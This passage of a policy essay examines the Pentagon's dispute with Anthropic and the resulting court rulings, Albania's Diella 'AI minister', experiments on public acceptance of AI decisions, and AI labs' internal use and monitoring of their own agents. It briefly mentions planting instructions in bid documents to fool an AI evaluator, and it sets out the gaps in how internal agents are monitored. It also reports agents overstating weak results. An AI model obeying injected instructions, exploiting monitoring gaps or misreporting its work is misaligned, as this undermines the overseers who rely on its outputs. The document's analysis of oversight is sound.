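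The department says the move away from Claude went well. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Later in the autumn, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. If so, removing them took longer than the 180-day deadline allowed but less time than Saunders had estimated.

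Michael led the negotiations and wrote the memo that justified the ban, so he has reason to play down the disruption, while the contractors who complained had reason to exaggerate it. Neither side has offered a measurement, such as how long an intelligence query took before and after. Users' preference for a newer ChatGPT over an older Claude is also weak evidence about the choice of supplier, since they might have preferred a newer Claude too. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed this at least as much to features those systems lacked, such as AI agents and access to email, as to the model.

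It is also unclear whether the removal is complete. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was "far from clear" that the military had weaned itself off Anthropic, but the reports of difficulty they cite are from March. Michael's own words are better grounds for doubt. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for other uses. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities.

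### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and won only one of the cases.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
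| Was the designation punishment for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced his decision. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But the evidence showed that a deployed model stays fixed, Anthropic cannot access it, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government had largely abandoned the claim by the time she ruled.

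Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. However, she accepted that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), written by Judge Gregory Katsas, depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its reasons (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But he worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military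 operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Under this reading, many suppliers could be risks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the label would fit a logistics firm that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying. The definition would also cover most AI companies, since they generally train their models to refuse some requests. The government must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but according to the law firm, the court did not examine those findings very closely.

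Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This is presumably a slip for "did not", since the majority thought it did.

Both rulings can be right about their statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, where Lin saw retaliation and the D.C. Circuit saw only a reaction to failed negotiations. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' defence work, but contractors may use it in their other work.

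On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the court had not ruled by 20 November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to. That forecast is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

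### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and that "unelected tech executives" should not overrule them. The argument is strongest when the military has no other supplier. While the Pentagon relied on Claude alone, Anthropic's terms of service effectively set military policy on two serious matters, and voters could not remove Amodei. Commanders also need to know before an operation whether a tool will do what they ask.

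But an elected government is itself bound by law, and "all lawful uses" leaves the department to judge, often in secret, what the law allows. In Australia, elected ministers oversaw the Robodebt scheme, which was unlawful. Hegseth's argument supports buying from another supplier, but it doesn't by itself justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its own payroll. Anthropic never contested the department's right to switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

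Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier knows how its product fails. Amodei wrote that the limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier that refuses to approve its product for a task it can't do is not taking command of the army. This argument is convincing for autonomous weapons but less so for surveillance, where the greater fear is that Claude would do the job well. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was that the law had fallen behind, and a company has no special standing to decide that.

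A company can still decline work it thinks wrong without claiming any public authority, as a printer may turn down a pamphlet. The difficulty is that a refusal carries much more weight when the customer can't easily go elsewhere. (Another proposal would have AI systems themselves refuse unlawful orders, whatever their makers had agreed.)

Contracts and company policies are also poor substitutes for legislation. A statute would apply whichever model the military used, but a contract binds only the parties that sign it. When the department left Anthropic, the two limits no longer applied unless its new suppliers had insisted on their own. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had "never raised" such concerns, and Toh and Mullins write that the new deals appear to give the military more control over how it uses the models. The people whom the military might watch are not parties to any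 of these contracts and may never see them. Company policy can also change quickly, as when Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during a few months of talks.

Legislation is slow, and Congress might authorise exactly what Anthropic fears. Checking whether the military was obeying a law would also require access to classified uses. Until there is a law, a supplier's terms may be the only specific limit. That is a reason for the supplier to keep them, but the public shouldn't count on them to last.

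These positions conflict less than they seem to. A government can decide what to buy, a company what to sell, and a legislature what the government may do with its purchases. This arrangement stops working if the government has no realistic alternative to the company's product.

### What an institution needs to change supplier

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on control over AI, uses the term "retained option value" for whether an institution still has a workable alternative after committing to a technology. The alternative has to be workable technically, under the contract and for the organisation. Leaving a cloud provider, for example, can mean rewriting applications, moving large datasets, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff, so an agency with a legal right to leave may still be unable to do so without stopping its work.

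Suppose an intelligence office has built 130 workflows on one model. It needs a month to find them all, then 12 months to certify a replacement. The 12 months is the low end of Saunders's estimate, and the other figures are invented. Ten engineers, each rebuilding one workflow every two weeks, can finish in six months, while certification is under way. After certification, staff need a month of training.

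| Preparation | Months to switch |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Portable workflows only | 14 |
| A certified second supplier only | 8 |
| Both | 3.5 |
| Both, with regular rehearsals | 1.5 |

A workflow is portable if the office has stored it in ordinary files, without features that only one supplier offers, along with test questions whose answers the office knows. Portability cuts the rebuilding to half a week per workflow, or about a month and a half in total. On its own it saves no time, because the office has to wait a year for certification anyway. Having a second supplier helps much more, but the office would need portable workflows as well to meet a six-month deadline like the one Trump set.

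Regular rehearsals save the other two months by keeping the list of workflows up to date and giving staff practice with the second model. The office could move a few workflows to the second supplier for a week every quarter. It might then discover, while there is still time to act, that a contractor's tool depends on the first model, as Maven did.

Staff also have to understand the work well enough to tell whether the new model does it properly. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, while Michael praised its speed. Both may be right, and someone who knows the correct answer has to decide whether speed or consistency matters more. Until the replacement is ready, staff may have to do urgent tasks themselves. The Pentagon evidently still had people who could search the data in Excel, perhaps because it had used Claude for less than two years.

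How quickly an institution must replace a model also depends on how it gets the model. Anthropic could not switch off the copies already running on military systems, so the department would have first lost access to new versions while keeping the copies it had. An agency that uses a model over the internet could lose it within an hour. Such an agency needs a contract that guarantees service for long enough to replace the model.

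Someone must have the authority to order a change, and the people who use the system must be able to tell that person what the change would involve. Hegseth had the authority, but he announced his decision before anyone had written the risk assessment, and some of the staff who thought it was a mistake stalled. They might have been wrong about whether the Pentagon should give up Claude, but they knew which work would stop without it.

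Having two suppliers costs more because an institution has to certify and test both models and pay for the second even in years when it hardly uses it. A small agency might reasonably keep a second supplier only for work that can't wait.

### Do several suppliers solve the problem?

Michael similarly said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals. The department now uses several models.

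Using several suppliers protects the office more if their models can replace one another. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, through bankruptcy, a dispute or a technical failure. If two suppliers are interchangeable, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. But if three suppliers each do a different job, the chance of losing at least one is about 14%, nearly three times the risk with a single supplier. Michael says that each model has "different attributes depending on the mission". That may be a good reason to use all of them, but the office can't rely on them as backups until it has tested each one on the others' work.

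Suppliers may also depend on the same underlying service. If both of the interchangeable suppliers run on one cloud service that has a 2% chance of failing, the risk of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 2.2%. Adding a third supplier on the same cloud would reduce the risk of losing them all only to about 2%. The EU's overseers can inspect cloud companies that serve many banks, but inspections don't give those banks an alternative provider.

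Replacing Claude inside Maven does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. The military had been through a similar dispute in 2018, when Google withdrew from the original Project Maven after its employees protested. Palantir then took over the contract.

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee parts of this infrastructure, especially the data systems that feed the models. They would still let it buy commercial technology. This seems more realistic than building a rival to Claude, and it addresses a dependence that adding model suppliers would not. The government would have to pay more at first and hire people whom private firms also want.

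Competition between suppliers also weakens any limits they try to set. If three companies can do the same work, a refusal by one of them does little to hinder the military, and the refusing company loses the contract and may be punished as well. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As the department gets better at replacing its suppliers, their ethical objections provide less protection, and more depends on Congress.

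Having several suppliers also does not reduce dependence on AI itself. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wants them to learn a new skill, which is sensible. But if the models become unavailable in five years, the department may have fewer people who can do the work in Excel.

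## Albania's AI minister and public acceptance of AI authority

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot with the image of a woman in traditional costume, as a member of his cabinet. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and rid them of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Fourteen months later, the government was still preparing to use AI in procurement.

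### What the decrees did

The legal basis for Diella's title is a passage in two presidential decrees. The first, of 12 September 2025, appointed Rama as prime minister, and the second, three days later, appointed his cabinet. Both also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" for AI, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains, but neither appointed Diella to any position.

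The Albanian government's website calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. But El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that Diella has no building, staff or budget. At the 18 September session when parliament approved the cabinet, MPs watched a recorded video in which the avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

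### What the system does

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital infrastructure, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. It launched the chatbot in January 2025 to help people use e-Albania, the portal for official documents. By September the chatbot had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures quoted by Java News. Getting documents this way may well reduce petty corruption, since an official who never meets the applicant has fewer chances to ask for a bribe. Helping people use the portal was still Diella's actual job in January 2026, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a New York Times report.

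Progress on procurement has been slower. According to El País, the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in September 2026 that the project was "still in development" and that officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications.

On 17 November Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella will hold a file on each business, so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for their bids (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). He also announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle "a range of procurement processes" (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Preparing documents and storing files are much more modest tasks than awarding every tender. Albanian procurement does not seem to depend on Diella yet. If AKSHI switched it off, people would lose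 some help with the portal, but officials could presumably award contracts as before.

### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected their request by a majority, without deciding whether they were right. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces its announcement, which considers three possible grounds for hearing the case:

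- **Review of general rules.** The passages concern one person, the prime minister, so they do not lay down a general rule that the Court could review.
- **Disputes over powers.** The Court can settle conflicts between state bodies, but these MPs were not a party to one and had not shown that they had lost any power of their own.
- **Eligibility for office.** The Court can check whether an office-holder is qualified, but Diella does not hold an office.

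In its full reasons, published on 9 November, the Court described Diella as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently. This gave the opposition MPs part of what they wanted, but they could not have Diella's appointment annulled because, in law, nobody had appointed it.

The ruling also left the decrees with little legal effect. The Court found that they were not a sufficient basis for new powers, and that using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, in the words of Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The government will therefore need another legal basis if it wants software to help decide who wins a tender. The Court also called for human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone might have tampered with its data. Albania's government has received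 this warning while the procurement system is still in development, whereas Australia's welfare agency ran Robodebt for years before a court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt.

Two judges dissented, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). They thought the Court should have decided the case on its merits, because a minister has to be a person who bears political and legal responsibility. They rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image. Eight days after the Court published its reasons, the avatar presented the new procurement model in a video, and 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) still called it "Minister Diella".

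### An official who cannot be bribed

Rama has called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to keep dealings fair. He says Diella "never sleeps", needs no pay and has no personal interests, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. His argument deserves to be taken seriously, because the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, regularly criticises corruption in Albanian public procurement. Unlike a human evaluator, software has no relatives whose bids it might quietly score higher. It can also apply the same rule to every bid and record each step.

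But a bidder who can't bribe the evaluator can try to bribe someone else who affects the result. The first opportunity comes before the system receives any bids, when an official decides what to buy and how to score the offers. In an invented example, a city is buying ambulances. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, more expensive bids get proportionally fewer, and each bid also gets a quality score out of 100.

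| | Price | Quality | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | €1.0 million | 70 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| Bidder B | €1.2 million | 90 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

An official who sets the weight at 50% gives the contract to bidder B and costs the city another €200,000. The software would still calculate both totals correctly. A corrupt choice is hard to spot, because there might be a good reason to choose 50%.

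The AI system itself also creates opportunities for corruption. According to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026), Andi Hoxhaj of King's College London has asked whether Diella's makers could have set it up to let dubious contracts through. A bidder might also hide instructions to the AI in its documents, a trick that has fooled other language models. Someone who can secretly change the scoring program could do more damage than a corrupt human evaluator, because the change can distort every tender, not just those one evaluator handles.

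Anti-corruption prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, for the same offence the AI minister is supposed to prevent. In December 2025 they announced the house arrest of the agency's director-general and her deputy. They suspect that AKSHI officials rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, allegedly in return for bribes. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella for this.

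Corruption can also occur after the contract is awarded. If bidder A wins at €1.0 million and an official later approves €300,000 of unnecessary extras, the city pays more than bidder B would have charged. Or an official can accept ambulances that don't meet the specification. A system that only scores bids would not detect either problem.

Diella might remove the bribery of bid evaluators, which would help a lot if most bribes go to them and very little if most go to the people who write tenders and supervise contracts. Before the system goes into use, an independent body could test part of the claim by running past tenders through the program twice, swapping the companies' names the second time, and checking whether the same bids win. AKSHI should not run that test because it developed Diella, just as a bank shouldn't let a model's developers validate it.

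In November Rama promised that losing bidders would be able to "check every single page" because the process would be "manually auditable". That would be an improvement on a decision recorded only in Diella's system. To audit a decision, a losing bidder would need the criteria, the scores and a record of any changes to the program. Somebody would also need the power to cancel a wrongful award.

### Who can be questioned or removed

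El País reported in September that the government had never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The Constitutional Court has since said, in general terms, that responsibility stays with whichever body or official the law gives the power to decide, and that they cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid it.

This is sound in principle, but responsibility could be hard to assign in practice. If a company loses the ambulance contract because of a faulty score, the city will have signed the award, AKSHI will have maintained the program, and Rama will be responsible for how Diella works. Each could blame one of the others. Parliament can question Rama, but it is unlikely to remove a government over one ambulance contract.

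An ordinary minister can lose office without the government falling. In early 2026 Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, was under suspension in a criminal case. The Constitutional Court split four to four on Rama's request to lift the suspension, which left it in place, according to NOA's *Cilët janë gjyqtarët që votuan kundër kërkesës së Ramës për Ballukun?* (2026). The judges agreed that ministers can be held responsible for breaking the law. Officials could suspend Diella too, which might prevent more bad awards, but the company would still have no explanation and nobody would have faced any consequences.

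### Experiments on accepting AI decisions

Rama is betting that people will trust a machine where they distrust officials. Researchers have tested similar ideas in survey experiments, in which people read about a decision made in different ways and then rate it.

In an early study from 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about European Union decisions. Some read that politicians decided, some that an AI system decided alone, and some that politicians and AI decided together. The participants rated participation, procedure and results, Schmidt's three sources of legitimacy. They thought politicians deciding alone gave citizens the most say. On procedure and results, they rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone, but tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. The study predates ChatGPT, so people reading about an AI system now may imagine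 something quite different.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recruited 1,201 people in the UK. Each participant read three scenarios about tax, welfare benefits and bail. In each one, either officials did the work or AI took over routine tasks with clear benefits. Some versions of the AI scenario added a paragraph on a drawback: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people couldn't fully challenge its decisions, or that its reasoning was hard to see. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions on seven-point scales.

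| Scenario | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependence | below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to challenge | below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI, hard to understand | below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Even the favourable description made people feel less in control, though it raised their trust. Reading about a drawback increased the sense of lost control much more, by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations compared with officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency may encourage governments to expand their use of AI until the public notices the drawbacks.

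The comparison is a little biased against AI because the scenario with officials had no matching paragraph about their faults, such as losing files or favouring relatives. Such a paragraph might also have reduced trust. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people care about dependence, challenge and explanation than that they would still prefer officials who had the same faults. The results could be different in Albania, where many people may already expect officials to be corrupt.

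Earlier experiments suggest which safeguards people value. In a UK study published in 2023, Laszlo Horvath and colleagues varied the features of AI systems for processing visas and parking permits. People were generally more willing to accept systems that had more human involvement, were more accurate or allowed appeals. In 2022, Benjamin Chen and colleagues found that people thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but that a hearing and an understandable decision could narrow the gap.

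### Accepting an unwelcome decision

Most tenders have more losing bidders than winners, and Rama hopes Albanians will come to believe in "rightful winners and deserving losers". Political scientists call the willingness to accept a fair defeat "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 181 online workers, who voted on policies such as a $30 minimum wage and then saw decisions that went against their views.

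An AI interviewer had collected people's experiences in spoken interviews of about 45 minutes. A language model then predicted where each interviewee stood on each policy. Some participants could explore these predicted views on a chart, where they had to open three people's profiles and could hear those people in their own voices. These participants rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted them more and understood other people's views better than those who did not see it. They were not consistently more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

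The AI in this experiment collected and displayed opinions, and participants saw the outcome as a majority vote. The results therefore support letting losers hear other people's reasons, but they are not evidence that people will accept an AI's decision. The experiment also did not change anyone's wages, and a company that has just lost a year's work may find the result harder to accept.

Stated acceptance, even when sincere, is evidence only of descriptive legitimacy. If 90% of a sample approved of AI deciding bail, a defendant it detained unlawfully would still have just as valid a complaint. Similarly, the feeling of lost control that Wuttke and colleagues measured does not prove that a government has lost any control. Trust in their study was highest when the description left out the drawbacks, which suggests that a government could gain unearned acceptance by not mentioning them. Experiments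 like these are more useful for predicting which problems will provoke opposition than for deciding whether an AI system should have authority.

### Choosing an AI arbitrator

People can also agree to give an AI system authority over a dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes binding.

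Suppose a builder and a supplier disagree over a $40,000 invoice. Conventional arbitration might cost them a large part of that sum, so both may prefer a quick, cheap decision from an AI, even if it is slightly more likely to be wrong. They know the terms, run the same risk, and could have insisted on a human arbitrator. The loser can still complain if the process was dishonest, but has little ground for objecting to the use of AI.

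That reasoning depends on real consent. A customer who clicks "accept" on a company's terms may have agreed to arbitration without reading the clause, and long before any dispute arose. Agreeing to arbitration also doesn't mean agreeing to the use of AI. In 2025 a customer of the games company Valve asked a US court to set aside an award against him, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. Even the builder and the supplier might object if they had agreed to one model and a new version decided their case.

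People usually have no such choice about state power. A construction firm can decline to bid for Albanian contracts, but it may have few other customers for a motorway. Taxpayers have no say, though they would pay for a bad award. A benefit claimant or a defendant seeking bail can't take the matter to another state. Parliament can authorise the system on everyone's behalf, but that also binds people who voted against it, so they need a way to appeal and an official who answers for the result.

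An agency could let people ask for a human decision instead of the AI's. Whether they could really refuse the AI would depend on the alternative. If the AI decides a claim today and an officer would take six months, a claimant who owes rent on Friday will choose the AI, whatever she thinks of it.

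## AI laboratories that rely on their own models

By September 2026, when Albania's officials had only just finished writing the specifications for their AI procurement system, AI companies were using their own models for much of their work. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's researchers use agents to fix their software and monitor training.

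Staff at these laboratories can use new models months before customers, and no supplier can take those models away. The laboratories also employ more AI specialists than any public agency could, so a lack of expertise probably explains little of what goes wrong with their oversight. But a laboratory's main product is its next model, and a flaw that nobody notices in the current one could carry over into its successor. Some laboratories are working towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with little human help.

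### How Anthropic rates Claude's share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where the work is fully automated. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

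For example, a training run might slow down for no obvious reason. If a researcher tells Claude which logs to read and which causes to test, Claude is collaborating. If she asks it to find and fix the problem and reviews the result the next morning, Claude is leading. At AL5, Claude would notice the slowdown, fix it and deploy the fix by itself.

Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in its research and development, based on internal records such as Slack messages. In August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February, and collaborated on roughly another two-thirds (AL3). Together these made up more than 90% of the work, and none was rated AL5.

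The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work gets done. A team could let Claude lead a quarter of its projects and save no time if checking the results took as long as doing the work.

### How often people still intervene

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measures how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. An hour of agent work may achieve much more or much less than an hour of human work, so the ratio is better evidence of reliance than of output.

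OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't distinguish small clarifications from interventions that kept a task from failing. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

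OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. This saves time, but the sessions presumably also let experienced staff notice when several projects had the same fault.

An independent test also found that AI was better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so that they could not look up the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models and further credit for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help. But the papers' original authors graded the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

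The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent. They asked AI reviewers for comments, as instructed. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. AI criticism might therefore help a human supervisor, but an agent working alone can receive good criticism and make little use of it.

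Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, but the laboratories have since built stronger models. Anthropic reported a similar gap in *When AI builds itself*, saying that Claude matched skilled people at well-specified experiments but lagged well behind them in choosing goals.

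### Problems with the laboratories' own figures

A model that rates its own work may overstate its role. Suppose Claude led 190 of 1,000 pieces of work and collaborated on another 710. A rater that mistook one in ten collaborations for leadership would report that Claude led 261, or about 26%. The same mistake is a less likely explanation for the rise since February. If even a fifth of the work had been collaborative then, such a rater would have reported at least 2%, unless Anthropic had changed the model doing the rating. Outside experts could check by rating a random sample of 400 pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

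OpenAI has a similar problem. It used an AI agent to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its published success rates. If the agents failed at those tasks more often than at the others, the published rates are too high.

Counting code is more objective, but the count is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that this implies coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He also disclosed that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second person had, so an outside estimate of Anthropic's progress depended partly on Anthropic's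 own model.

METR later studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Progress on messier tasks, which are harder to grade, may have been slower.

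*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports a much higher figure from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, in which users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a researcher who finishes her part of a project 12 times faster may then have to wait for everybody else.

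If METR's two central estimates are right, Anthropic would work at about 60% of its present pace without the extra help from AI, and a year's progress would take 20 months. A delay that long would count as dependence on AI.

### Thresholds that a company sets for itself

Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that should follow. The threshold for automated research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on where its models stand. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report.

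According to a summary on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic judged in that report that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, that its models had not met the threshold, and that the risk was low. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy for the models. METR agreed that the risk was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

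On 10 November, five days after METR published that review, Anthropic told investors in a filing before its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The company based this decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A document from the previous day concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, and acting on a forecast is sensible if safeguards take months to prepare. By 19 November Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report.

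Anthropic wrote the threshold, changed it, measured itself against it and decided when it had crossed it. Banks, by contrast, rely on effective challenge from people who do not profit from a model. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, is also one of its founders. He may well be strict, but a founder probably cares how a stock market listing goes.

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss executives, but it learns about the models mostly from the people it supervises. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Members of the public can't sue them for getting that balance wrong.

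### Monitoring 30,000 agents

About 30,000 agents at a time worked on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Software screens each action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A second system looks for problems afterwards. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and that people see about 50 of them.

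People examine only 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week. These may be the right 50, but people could confirm that only by checking a random sample of the rest. If they read 3,000 of the others at random and found nothing serious, the flagged transcripts could still include about 100 serious cases a week. Reading 3,000 transcripts would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

Anthropic has more money for such checks than a benefits office does, but it also has a strong incentive to reduce them. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

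| | Writing | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours | 1 |
| AI writes ten times faster | 3 hours | 10 hours | 13 hours | 3.1 |
| AI writes 100 times faster | 0.3 hours | 10 hours | 10.3 hours | 3.9 |
| AI writes ten times faster, half the review | 3 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours | 5 |

Once AI writes code ten times faster than people, the laboratory gains more by halving human review than by making the AI another ten times faster. This is true even if the amount of code to review stays the same, and in practice it grows.

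Anthropic also had Claude review the August assessment of the risks its models pose. The review might catch mistakes that tired employees miss, though Claude may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

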